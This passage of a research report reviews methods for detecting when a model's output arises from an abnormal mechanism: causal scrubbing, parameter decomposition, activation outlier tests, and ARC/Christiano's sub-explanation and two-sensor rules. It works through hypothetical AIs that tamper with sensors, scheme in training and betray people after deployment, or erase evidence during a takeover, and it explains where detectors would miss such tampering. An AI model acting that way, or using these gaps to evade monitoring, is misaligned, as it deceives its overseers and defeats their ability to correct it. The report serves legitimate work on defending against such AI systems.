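The algorithm replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the model's output, starting with a reference input. For each dependency of a node that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which the interpretation has the same value as on the reference input, then repeats the process with that input as the reference. For everything else that feeds into the node, it uses the activations from a single random input. The average result over many runs is the "scrubbed" expectation, which should be close to the model's actual average if the hypothesis captures everything that matters.

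Redwood's own hypotheses did only moderately well. On a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, the full hypothesis recovered 72% of performance, where 100% is the loss of the intact model and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. On a network that continues repeated sequences of text, a simple hypothesis recovered 35%, and a much more detailed one recovered 86%. One co-author has since said that the method's main contribution was negative results, and that these led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later.

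Causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis by its average performance across inputs, but we can adapt it to a single input by always using that input as the reference. We then compare the model's actual reward with its reward after scrubbing. Two hypotheses about the day-50 model show how much the result depends on the starting point.

The first is that only h matters. On day 55, we keep h at 1 and take c and t from random clean inputs. This changes c to 1, so the model switches to its honest plan and still gets a reward of 1. Because the reward hasn't changed, the tampering passes the test, but we have learned only that the honest plan would have worked. Comparing the plans instead of the rewards would have revealed the switch.

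The second hypothesis is that c and h matter but t doesn't. When we leave c at 0 and replace only t, the average reward falls to 0.5, which shows that the model was relying on t. On the clean set, both hypotheses preserve the average reward of 0.9 exactly, so scrubbing gives no reason to prefer the second.

The second hypothesis is also limited because, as Redwood acknowledges, the algorithm can only use replacements from the available data. No clean input has c = 0, so we have to use the value from day 55 itself.

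### Scoring each component of the weights

Unlike causal scrubbing, which needs someone to propose a hypothesis, parameter decomposition tries to find a network's mechanisms automatically and score each one on every input. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, and aims for as few of them as possible to be needed on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered across many neurons and layers, but together they should form a single component. Removing it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

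Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates each component's importance from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change. It then runs the network with only the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

Gradients can be a poor guide to what happens when a component disappears altogether, and researchers rarely know the right k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore define importance directly in terms of removal. Component i has a causal importance gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 on an input x. To test it, they multiply the component by

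mᵢ = gᵢ(x) + (1 − gᵢ(x))·rᵢ

where rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays intact. One with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The scores are correct if the output stays about the same for every possible choice of the r's.

It isn't possible to test every value of r, so the method trains small networks to predict the importances and checks them with random values of r. It also penalises high importances, because otherwise it could give every component an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

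A successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the removals that would do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used it on a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 components that were important at least once. On average, the model used 205 of them at each position in a text.

All three methods minimise a weighted sum of losses, though they pursue some of the aims differently:

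| Aim | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components add up to the original weights | Squared difference between the weights and the sum | Same | Squared size of the leftover weights |
| Important components reproduce the output | Output error with only the top k components | Output error under random removals, in the whole network and in one layer at a time | Output error under random removals and under the worst removals found |
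| Few components matter on each input | Built into the choice of k | Sum of the importances, each raised to a power | Same |
| Each component is simple | Penalty on matrices with high rank, meaning many independent directions | Every component is a rank-one matrix | Rank-one matrices, plus a penalty on components that are important on many inputs |

The 2026 paper uses a second definition of "active", based on how strongly a component responds to the activations it receives. A component can be active in this sense without being causally important, because later parts of the network may suppress its effect before it reaches the output.

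Suppose a decomposition of the day-50 model separates the weights behind the honest plan from those behind the tampering plan. These methods compare outputs rather than rewards, so they would detect which plan the model chose. The honest component would have importance 1 and the tampering component 0 on clean days, and the reverse on day 55. We could then flag any input on which a component becomes important for the first time.

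But a decomposition trained only on the clean set might not find the tampering component. Removing the tampering weights never changes the output on the days in that set, so nothing forces the method to separate them from other unused weights. In the adversarial version, they could end up in the leftover, which has an importance of 0 on every input by definition. The networks that predict importance would also not have been trained on c = 0. To be confident of catching the tampering, we would need to include later days in the training data or test removals directly on day 55.

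### Looking for unusual activations

Outlier detection needs no explanation at all. A simple version records the model's activations on the clean set and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new input with activations a, it then computes

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

which measures how far the activations are from their mean, in units that allow for their usual variation and correlations. It flags the input if d² is above some threshold. On language models, no detector that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested was effective across all models and tasks.

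One of Neyman's two objections to this approach is that it treats every direction in the activations as equally important, when some affect the model's behaviour much more than others.

Suppose the day-50 model has 4,096 independent, normally distributed activations. On clean inputs, d² averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. One of these activations represents c, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On day 55 this activation is 0, which is ten standard deviations below its mean, but this adds only about 100 to d². The total is just over one standard deviation above average, so the test would probably miss the one change that matters.

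The test could also flag an honest model. If another activation records the date and days 1 to 40 are equally common, day 55 is about three standard deviations above that activation's mean, whatever the model does with the date.

Neyman also objects that outlier detection may work only if being anomalous is a linear function of the activations. For example, three activations might each be 1 or −1, with a product that is always 1 on the clean set. If the four possible combinations are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated. A new input where all three are −1 is anomalous because the product is −1, but its d² is 3, the same as for every clean input.

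Anyone monitoring the product would notice the change immediately. Neyman hopes to find features like this, which causally explain why the model does well, and to look for outliers in those features instead of in the raw activations.

### When two mechanisms give the same output

The day-50 model uses only one plan at a time. The tests disagree more sharply when either of two mechanisms would be enough to produce the output. Consider a model that computes "p or q", so its output is 1 if at least one of p and q is on. On the clean set, p and q always agree, and both are on for half the inputs. (Except where a source is named, the analysis of this model is this report's own.)

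| What we switch off | Output with p and q both on | Output with p off and q on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When p and q are both on, switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one at a time would classify both as inactive. That can't be right, because nothing else in the model turns the output on. Removing both shows that the pair matters, but not how much each contributes.

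The choice between single and joint removals on the clean set affects how we judge an input with p off and q on. Removing q changes the output on this input, so q is active. With single removals, q would never have counted as active on the clean set when the output was 1, so we would flag it as a new mechanism. With joint removals, we would already know that q belonged to an active pair, and might let the input pass.

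*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that performs a task. Most methods start with a normal run and replace activations with ones from a corrupted input. A method that tests connections one by one and discards those that seem unnecessary keeps only one input to an "or". In our example, it would discard p because q is still there, then keep q because nothing else is left. If it tested q first, it would keep p instead. Gradient-based methods miss both inputs, since a tiny change to either has no effect.

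The opposite procedure starts with a corrupted run and restores one normal activation at a time. In our example, p and q would both be off at first, and restoring either would turn the output on, so this procedure finds both routes. But it misses mechanisms that need two parts at once, because restoring only one does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures to find both kinds of mechanism without testing every combination of parts. In language models, they found that "or" connections typically link backup routes for the same function.

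Parameter decomposition does account for combinations of removals. Suppose the network computes min(1, p + q), which is the same as "p or q" when each is 0 or 1, and a separate component supplies each term. When p and q are both 1, the output stays at 1 under every permitted removal only if the two components' importances add up to at least 1. The importances therefore can't both be 0, so the method avoids the mistake that comes from testing only single removals.

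The two components' importances could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each, depending on how training penalizes high importances. If the penalty is the sum of the squares, it is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 when one component has all the importance, so training favors the split. If the penalty is the sum of the square roots, it is about 1.41 for the split and still 1 for a single component, so training favors a single component, and which one is arbitrary. Whether q counts as active can therefore depend on the exponent that researchers chose for the penalty.

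Random removals may also fail to show that backups matter. Suppose n components can each supply the output in this way, but all wrongly have an importance of 0. A random removal reveals the mistake only if n random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, which has probability 1/n!. This probability is one half for two components, but about one in 3.6 million for ten. An adversarial search could find the mistake immediately by removing all ten.

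Joint removal isn't enough, because two components might cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, although removing only one would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) count both as important, because they require *every* set of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the output.

They also justify this rule with a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate component for each training input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input, and call it unimportant on every other input. Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together would then leave exactly the right output on each input, but the result would be a lookup table that showed nothing about how the model works. The stricter rule excludes it because components made for other inputs would interfere if they stayed in place.

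The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components accounts for the output on x₁ and another accounts for the output on x₂, the two sets together should account for both. In principle, researchers could build up an explanation of the whole model this way, which is the reverse of restriction.

Their decomposition only partly meets this standard. They measured the damage from removals using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps, even though the search could only remove weights that the method had scored as at least partly unimportant. They don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because such a search can exploit faint interference from parts of the network that hardly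 matter, but they aren't sure how much robustness is enough. A low importance score therefore shows only that the removals tried in training had little effect.

Causal scrubbing handles the "or" better on the clean set than on a single input. If we claim that only p matters, the algorithm takes q from a random input. When p is off, q will then be on half the time, which raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75 and exposes the mistake. On a single input with both on, though, replacing q alone has no effect. To show that p and q matter there, scrubbing also has to replace them together. Taking both values from one random clean input lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5. Because p and q always agree on the clean set, scrubbing can't detect a hypothesis that mistakes one for the other, a limitation that Redwood acknowledges.

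Outlier detection can detect that p is off while q is on if it accounts for correlations and other activations don't obscure the signal. If it checks p and q separately, both values are ordinary. Either way, it doesn't show whether q is an acceptable reason for the output.

Tests that start from an explanation can flag the input or pass it, depending on the explanation. One explanation of the clean set is that the output is on exactly when p is on. With p off and q on, it predicts 0, but the output is 1, so we flag the input. An equally accurate explanation in terms of q predicts 1, so the input passes. If we use both p and q, with the premise that they always agree, the premise fails and we flag the input. If we explain the output as "p or q", there is no such premise, and the input passes.

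All four explanations account for every output on the clean set, so their accuracy there doesn't distinguish them. Christiano has proposed a rule for choosing among sub-explanations when they disagree about a new input.

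## Christiano's rule for choosing among sub-explanations, and unfamiliar inputs

When several explanations fit the clean set equally well but disagree about a new input, Christiano's rule is to use the least favourable one. In the "p or q" model, we would flag an input with p off and q on, because the explanation that cites only p fails there. When p and q are both on, each explanation works and the input passes.

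Christiano designed the rule to measure how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons, even though nobody can say in advance which reasons are acceptable. In ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, he notes that a messy network may have a thousand heuristics for predicting that the diamond stays in place. Sensor tampering may also be one of its reasons, since it can have some small probability even if no example in the data contains it. So he assumes only that people have prepared the clean set carefully enough that all the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε of the effect, rather than trying to label each reason as good or bad.

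### Dropping reasons from a list

In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, only one of which operates at a time. They occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N. Christiano calls a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if

sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For a new input, we work out what share of the effect each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest share as the input's score. If even one plausibly good set doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe, we assume it appears safe for an abnormal reason. We would reject any plan to protect the diamond that has a low score.

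This rule is cautious because its score can't be higher than the share that the good reasons explain. The real set of good reasons carries at least 1 − ε of the effect, so it is always one of the sets we check.

Here is an example with four reasons whose probabilities add up to 1. (The numbers, and the calculations in the rest of this section except where a source is named, are this report's own.)

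| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | Can we drop it at ε = 0.01? | Can we drop it at ε = 0.11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | No | No |
| The locked door keeps a robber out | 0.30 | No | No |
| A guard stops a robber inside | 0.099 | No | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |

At ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must carry at least 0.99. We can leave out tampering, because the other reasons carry 0.999, but leaving out the guard would reduce the total to 0.901. An input where the guard stops a robber therefore scores 1, and a tampered input scores 0.

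At ε = 0.11, a set needs to account for only 0.89, so we can leave out the guard, or even the guard and tampering together. The inputs where the guard did his job then also score 0, and we flag about one ordinary input in ten. If ε were too small, say 0.0005, we couldn't leave out anything, and we wouldn't flag tampering.

In this simple case, we can drop a reason exactly when its share of the effect is no more than ε. The rule works if every good reason is more common than all the bad ones put together, and if ε falls in the gap between them. Here, any ε from 0.001 to just under 0.099 works.

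ARC gives an extreme case with no gap. Suppose ε is one in a billion and the diamond appears safe because of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence (the tendency of objects to stay the same from one moment to the next). On each input where the diamond appears safe, the reason is one of these kinds, whose share is no bigger than ε. We can't tell it apart from tampering, so we would flag every such input.

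Christiano suggests making ε smaller. Half a billionth would clear all billion types, but tampering must then be rarer than that. To be 95% confident that it is rarer than even one in a billion, someone would have to check about three billion random inputs and find no tampering. He also suggests having the AI produce plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like those on the clean set. Tampering should then be about as rare among the plans as it was in the data, so a plan that works for a rare reason would be less suspicious.

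Christiano calls false alarms of this kind mild and "extremely manageable". That may be too optimistic for a network with a long tail of rare heuristics. Whether the false alarms are manageable also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. If we replaced "a guard stops a robber" with 99 different ways of stopping one, each with a probability of 0.001, we could drop any one of them at ε = 0.01 and would flag them all.

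### When several mechanisms contribute at once

Christiano acknowledges that real explanations won't come as a list of separate reasons. In the general version of the rule, we start with an explanation of the behaviour on the clean set and consider its sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores the others. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it accounts for a fraction 1 − ε of the behaviour on the clean set. The score of a new input is the smallest effect that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for on that input.

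For example, suppose f is the sum of three independent mechanisms that account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of its variance. On a new input, f is 2 above its average, and the three mechanisms contribute 0.5, 0.1 and 1.4 of that. At ε = 0.01, we can drop only the mechanism that accounts for 0.5% of the variance. The other two contribute 0.6 out of 2, so the score is 0.3, and we conclude that the normal reasons account for part of the behaviour.

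This mechanism contributed a little on the clean set, typically about 0.07 if the total variance there is 1. On the new input it contributes twenty times as much. The rule can therefore catch a familiar mechanism that does far more than usual, as well as one that never operated before.

The rule could also catch a change in a decision that never varied on the clean set. In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano considers a model that decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against people, and always chooses to tell the truth on the clean set. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain all the variation on that set. If the model later decides to lie about the diamond, this sub-explanation won't explain its answer, so we flag it.

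The rule also applies to the two hypotheses about the day-50 model, only one of which fails on day 55. That one failure is enough for the rule to flag the input, provided that both hypotheses count as sub-explanations.

ARC had only begun to work this out in late 2022. It was focusing on models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts the output's variance on the clean set, so that it would at least have an explanation to break into parts.

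### What counts as a sub-explanation

The rule depends heavily on which sub-explanations we allow. Christiano writes that choosing one should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases as good or bad.

To see why, suppose that any set of inputs counts as a sub-explanation. Let the clean set contain N equally likely inputs on which the diamond appears safe, and let x* be one of them. The set of all the others accounts for 1 − 1/N of the effect, so it is plausibly good whenever N is at least 1/ε. But it leaves out x*, so x* scores 0. The same argument applies to every input in the clean set, so at ε = 0.01 we would flag all of them if the set had a hundred inputs or more. A new input also scores 0, because the whole clean set is plausibly good and doesn't include it.

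ARC's post words the worry differently, warning that with unrestricted cherry-picking we could always find a plausibly good reason "that explains any given instance". Christiano probably meant "doesn't explain". The rule takes a minimum, so it flags an input if even one plausibly good sub-explanation fails on it, however many others succeed. The post's claim is true as worded, but it would only be a problem for a rule that took the maximum, under which every input would pass. Christiano makes a similar slip in a reply to a comment on the post, where he suggests flagging an input if we *can't* find a sub-explanation that fits the clean set but fails on the input, though the post describes the procedure itself clearly.

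Using terms of a sum avoids the problem because we can't drop a mechanism on just one input. In the example with four reasons, to reject an input where the door kept a robber out, we would have to ignore the door on every input and lose 30% of the effect. With a billion equally common reasons, this no longer helps, because dropping any one of them loses almost none of the effect.

Nobody has specified what the terms should be for a real network. Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations to avoid false alarms among the problems that might have no solution.

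Too few sub-explanations would cause the opposite problem. If no plausibly good one leaves out the tampering, the tampering passes as normal. Ramana Kumar raised a version of this in the comments on ARC's post. A model's "object permanence" might be a group of circuits that resembles object permanence only on the clean set. If those circuits also predict a stable image after a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, the normal explanation still applies even though the diamond is gone.

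Christiano replied that this would defeat the rule only if *every* sub-explanation that fits the clean set also fits the new input. He didn't think that could happen, and asked for a concrete case that specified what the robber had done and which circuits could explain both the normal images and the faked ones. Neither he nor the commenters produced one, but counterexamples are hard to search for because "explanation", the rule's central term, has no agreed definition.

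### A clever defence looks like tampering

A more serious kind of false alarm arises when we want an AI to do something new. Christiano describes three ways the diamond can appear safe:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- Someone tampers with the sensors.

Christiano writes that the method may "work too well". If the clean set contains no robbery attempts, the clever defence is as unfamiliar as the tampering. Neither accounts for any of the effect on the clean set, so we can drop either without explaining any less of it. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because a mechanism with a share of 0 can be dropped at any ε.

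Christiano still thinks the idea is worth pursuing, mainly because he sees plausible ways to fix the problem. He also argues that an AI could still do things no human could, and find solutions no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the usual mechanism. For problems such as deceptive alignment, he thinks it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them more closely.

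Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, thought this underrated the difficulty, since we typically want things to happen for unusual reasons. If we ask an AI for a cure for a cancer that nobody can treat, there are no earlier cures to compare it with, so it can't work "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that we want the patient to *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but the patient can *remain healthy* for an unusual one. He was more confident in the choice of research problem than in his particular fix. He thought the problem was hard and useful enough to be worth solving even without unfamiliar situations.

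### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In his interview with Filan, Xu split the problem into two versions. In the in-distribution version, later inputs come from the same source as the clean set, but the model might do something terrible on one in a billion of them. We can then flag anything new without raising many false alarms, because the clean set is large, and more data would make false alarms rarer still.

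He would put every mechanism that operates on the clean set on a whitelist. When the model used any other mechanism, people would inspect it and add it to the list if it was harmless. This works only if the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up and the AI doesn't need to do things they can't understand. Xu therefore thinks it matters more whether we can tolerate an alarm for every rare new event than whether the inputs strictly come from the same distribution.

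A whitelist assumes that the clean set contains no tampering, which is a stronger assumption than Christiano's rule makes. If the set contains one unnoticed case, tampering goes on the list and will never raise an alarm. Christiano's rule allows contamination up to ε, but it may reject good mechanisms that are equally rare.

The out-of-distribution version is harder. Xu's worry about the first date in 2024 applies here, though he hopes that not every new value will set off an alarm. If a model has learned to add, it can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever seen. An AI journalist that has never covered a coup could still report on one in the usual way, by describing what its cameras show, and we would want an alarm only if it started making things up. The date and the larger numbers are both new values, so whether an alarm makes sense must depend on the explanation. It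 makes sense if the explanation relied on the year being before 2024, but not if the explanation covers how the model handles dates in general.

This doesn't help when the AI really does need a new approach. If a meteor were heading for Earth, people would want the AI to do something drastic to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Filan asked what notion of a mechanism would distinguish these two actions. In another of his examples, an AI that has only ever built walls to protect the diamond can now keep it safe only by beating the devil at chess. Xu agreed that this would probably count as a different mechanism.

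His answer was to check less of the causal chain. We could leave out how the AI came up with its plan, feed the plan to a model that predicts its results, and ask only why the diamond appears on camera. The AI could put the diamond there "for any reason", including by winning at chess, as long as it appeared on camera "for the normal reason". This requires a way to refer to the diamond's presence separately from anything that might have caused it.

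### Using two sensors to point at the diamond

Christiano doesn't think this is possible with only one sensor. If "the diamond is safe" just means "whatever normally turns the sensor on", it could refer to any point in the chain of causes. It might mean that the diamond is in its place, or that no robber came.

With two sensors, we can trace both readings back to where their causes meet. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate sits underneath it. If nobody comes, or a clever defence stops a robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. But if a robber tampers with each sensor, the readings have separate causes that don't meet at the diamond.

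Xu gave Filan an example in which the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. Because the diamond turns on both sensors, they are both on at the same time half the time, whereas independent sensors would both be on only a quarter of the time. An explanation of the clean set has to account for that extra quarter.

ARC's proposal is to change the rule as follows:

1. Find the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of how often both sensors are on in the clean set.
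2. Keep only those that also account for each sensor's reading, taken separately, on the new input.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of both sensors being on together on the new input, and use that as the score.

Suppose a clever defence has kept the diamond safe. A sub-explanation must include this fact to account for the camera's reading. To account for the clean set, it must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. Together these facts explain why both sensors are on, so the input passes even though nobody has seen the defence before.

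Suppose the robber has tampered with both sensors. The sub-explanation has to include the tampering with the camera and the plate to account for each sensor's reading. But it can leave out tampering's contribution to the agreement between the two readings. If someone tampers with both sensors on one clean input in 10,000, this contribution is about 0.04% as large as the diamond's. Xu suggests requiring 99.9% of the variance, so we could drop this contribution. Nothing would then explain why both sensors are on for the tampered input, and we would flag it.

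In his example of how this would affect an AI's choices, the AI can flip any of five levers for $1 each. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors directly. A search for the cheapest way to get both readings would choose the last two levers and save a dollar. The new rule would reject that plan and accept the wall.

The most puzzling step is explaining that each sensor is on without explaining that both are. Xu conceded that this sounds absurd, but he hopes we can leave out even an obvious deduction if the explanation of the clean set doesn't need it.

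Whether we can leave out the tampering depends on the kind of explanation we start with. If the explanation uses covariances, the diamond and the tampering contribute separately, so we can drop the tampering and keep the diamond. An explanation that works by cases might include the argument that when the diamond is there, the camera is on and the plate is on, and therefore both are on. If all the cases share that last step, we need it to explain the clean set, but it also lets the tampering pass. If each case has its own copy of the step, we can drop the copy for tampering.

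So the repair seems to suit explanations based on covariances, although it is hard to draw conclusions about a single input from these. Christiano thought the repair was plausible for cumulant propagation, but he had mostly set it aside until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work.

Another problem Filan raised is that tampering can have a common cause too. If a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, both will, and its intention explains why they agree. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting something doesn't make it happen and the AI's plan still has to interfere with each sensor. He admitted that he found this confusing, and that a model that only makes predictions was simpler to think about than one that chooses actions.

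They also discussed whether the rule would flag harmless improvements to the sensors, such as helping the people who watch the cameras to concentrate. Xu tentatively suggested changing only a few things at a time. For example, if people added a sixth camera to the original five, the AI would ignore it at first. They could use the original five to build a new clean set that included the sixth, then start again from there. Xu considered this outside the scope of the current work.

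Xu thought that most likely none of this would work. But if the approach did work for familiar inputs, he expected it to work for unfamiliar ones too.

### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that any rule based on a set of examples can correctly separate normal cases from abnormal ones. In his example, the clean set contains no nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, so that the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. He finds it hard to believe that a method could classify this as normal while still classifying sensor tampering as abnormal.

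According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that cases as strange as this would cause false alarms, but they expected them only in outlandish situations. He expected them constantly, even when a robber simply used a different kind of drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

The two-sensor rule is one possible answer to the nanobot example. Whatever the battle looked like, both sensors would still be on because the diamond was in its place. Matolcsi describes a related idea that ARC later discussed, which relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI honestly defends the diamond and we remove half of its actions, the robber may succeed, but the cameras will then all show an empty vault. If the AI instead fakes the images and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none.

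To use this, we would need a model that predicts what the cameras will show after each plan. We would remove different parts of a plan and look for predictions that contradict each other. This differs slightly from the two-sensor rule because one of the readings changes here. The two-sensor rule requires the sub-explanation to account for both readings and looks for a failure to explain why they occur together.

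Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several doubts. The most basic is that nobody knows how to carry it out, or why it needs ARC's kind of explanation. We could delete parts of a plan at random, or add noise to the model's activations, without explaining anything. He supports such experiments, but the idea looked to him like something ARC had added after realising that the original method couldn't handle unfamiliar inputs.

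He also notes that a plan has exponentially many parts we could remove, but he expects an efficient search to get around this. When each camera needs its own act of tampering, even a random search should work. With ten cameras, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep or remove each act, and only two (keeping all or removing all) leave the cameras in agreement, so a random choice would expose the tampering more than 99% of the time.

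That calculation fails if one action falsifies every camera's image. In Matolcsi's example, an AI hires people to do the tampering or builds another AI to do it. Removing the hiring makes every camera show the truth instead of a diamond.

Adding more cameras may not help either. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* observes that if a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a dataset, a successful AI takeover could erase any evidence that the sensors had recorded. The fake record would look coherent because someone designed it to. In the same post, Christiano discusses a different approach, which tries to detect deliberate tampering. He argues that we shouldn't give up on a method too early because tampering might be delegated to outside agents. An agent that tampers on purpose must still do something that we could in principle detect, and people could watch for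 attempts to delegate. But we would need to examine the agent's work as well as the plan that created it.

We might instead remove parts of the *explanation* of why the plan works. The explanation would have to mention that the hired people will tamper with each camera, and we could remove that fact for one camera only. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work in general. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether removing such a fact would make the predicted images incoherent.

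An honest plan can also be fragile. If a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake the images, the AI has to defend both the diamond and the cameras. Removing half of its actions may leave some cameras working and others under the robber's control, so the images disagree and we flag the honest plan. Matolcsi says ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution.

The two-sensor rule may do better here, because it would have to keep the defence of both sensors to account for their separate readings. The diamond would then explain why they agree. But nobody has a working version of either method to test on this case.

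In a 2026 discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggested asking about consequences instead. People could use an explanation of how a model works to estimate the chance that they would find something that looks horribly wrong if they investigated a particular incident. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. A harmless plan, such as the nanobot defence, wouldn't raise it merely by being unfamiliar.

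This still fails if the takeover would fool the investigators. Christiano suggested asking what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment and carried out a large investigation. He thought good answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but he called the approach "far from bulletproof". He said researchers would eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

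## Whether the verdict on one input is well defined and can be computed

Christiano's rule assumes that there is a fact about whether the usual mechanism or something else produced the output on a single input. Sometimes nothing in the input or the model determines this. In other cases the answer depends on how broadly we describe the mechanism, or there is an answer but it takes too long to compute.

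### One glider or two

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules a glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps.

ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection uses gliders for a small version of the diamond problem. A 100 × 100 grid has sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), each reporting whether one cell is alive. An agent can send in gliders from the edge, and a model predicts the sensor readings from the starting grid and the agent's gliders. In the clean set, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled the 50 squares between them. On a new input, two separate gliders hit the two sensors 200 steps apart, so the readings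 fit the usual pattern even though nothing travelled from one sensor to the other.

Such coincidences can be rare. In a similar example from ARC, the sensors are 25 squares apart and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but this pattern occurs on 0.01%, so coincidence accounts for about 1% of the patterns. Always answering "one glider" would be right about 99% of the time on ordinary inputs, but wrong whenever an agent deliberately sent two. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and toy models in this section are this report's own.)

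The numbers are less lopsided for the earlier product example, in which h copies g half the time and is independent of it otherwise, giving a mean product of 0.5. The product equals 1 in all of the copied cases and half of the independent ones, or 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the time. If we see a product of 1, the probability that h copied g is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

Whether we can do better than 2/3 depends on what the model receives and computes. Suppose the copying happens out in the world, and the model only receives g and h and multiplies them. Its weights are fixed, so on the input (1, 1) its activations are the same whether or not h is a copy, and no test of them can separate the two cases. Our best guess is "linked", which will be wrong a third of the time.

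If the model computes a switch that controls whether h copies g, a finer explanation that cites the switch settles every case. If the model has only a noisy signal that matches the switch 90% of the time, an explanation that cites the signal only shifts the odds. Given a product of 1, the odds of a link start at 2 to 1. They rise to 18 to 1 (about 95%) if the signal is "on" and fall to 2 to 9 (about 18%) if it is "off".

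I think we should accept the probability in the first case. If nothing in the computation depends on whether h is a copy, the two possibilities differ only in the model's surroundings, not in any mechanism that a verdict could describe.

The gliders are a more hopeful case, because the model receives the whole starting grid, which determines whether there is one glider or two. If the model simulates the grid step by step, we can check its state halfway through, when a single glider would be near (50, 50). A model that only works out the two arrival times may never compute these intermediate states, so we would have to run the simulation ourselves. ARC expects a model would probably need extra training targets, such as the full state of the grid, to learn the dynamics at all.

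The verdict also depends on how much of the system we count as the model. In another of ARC's test cases, a program turns 10,000 bits into an image by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually the detector fires because the program drew a square there, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. If the pixels are identical, the detector's activations alone can't distinguish the two cases. ARC proposes looking at the activations of the program and the detector together, which differ because the bits that make the program draw a square are not the same as those that make it draw four lines.

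The vault is like the gliders in this respect. The model receives the plan for guarding the diamond, so the input should usually determine whether the plan involves tampering. We don't know whether we can tell this from the model's computation.

### How broadly to describe the mechanism

In the Game of Life, patterns called glider guns emit a steady stream of gliders. If a gun fires a glider past both sensors, most people would say the readings have the usual cause. But if the explanation of the clean set includes how gliders normally arise, by chance in the starting grid, it fails on the gun's glider. If the explanation describes the mechanism more broadly, as a glider passing from one sensor to the other, it holds for this input.

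The broader description gives the answer we want for gliders, but it may give the opposite for a model that is scheming against people. Matolcsi points out, as Filan did with the day-50 model, that such a model behaves well in training and betrays people later for "the usual reason", to gain power. If we describe the mechanism narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, his worry about false alarms returns. He never understood why ARC believed there had to be a line between the two.

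Christiano replies, as he did for the paperclip maker, that in training the outputs vary with the model's beliefs, and after deployment they vary with its strategy. We can check this on a toy model that outputs whether the diamond is safe. Let b be the answer the model believes and u the answer that would help its plans. The model gives an answer w points for matching b and one point for matching u, then picks the answer with the most points. The weight w is 10 in training, because a false answer could expose the model, and 0.1 after deployment.

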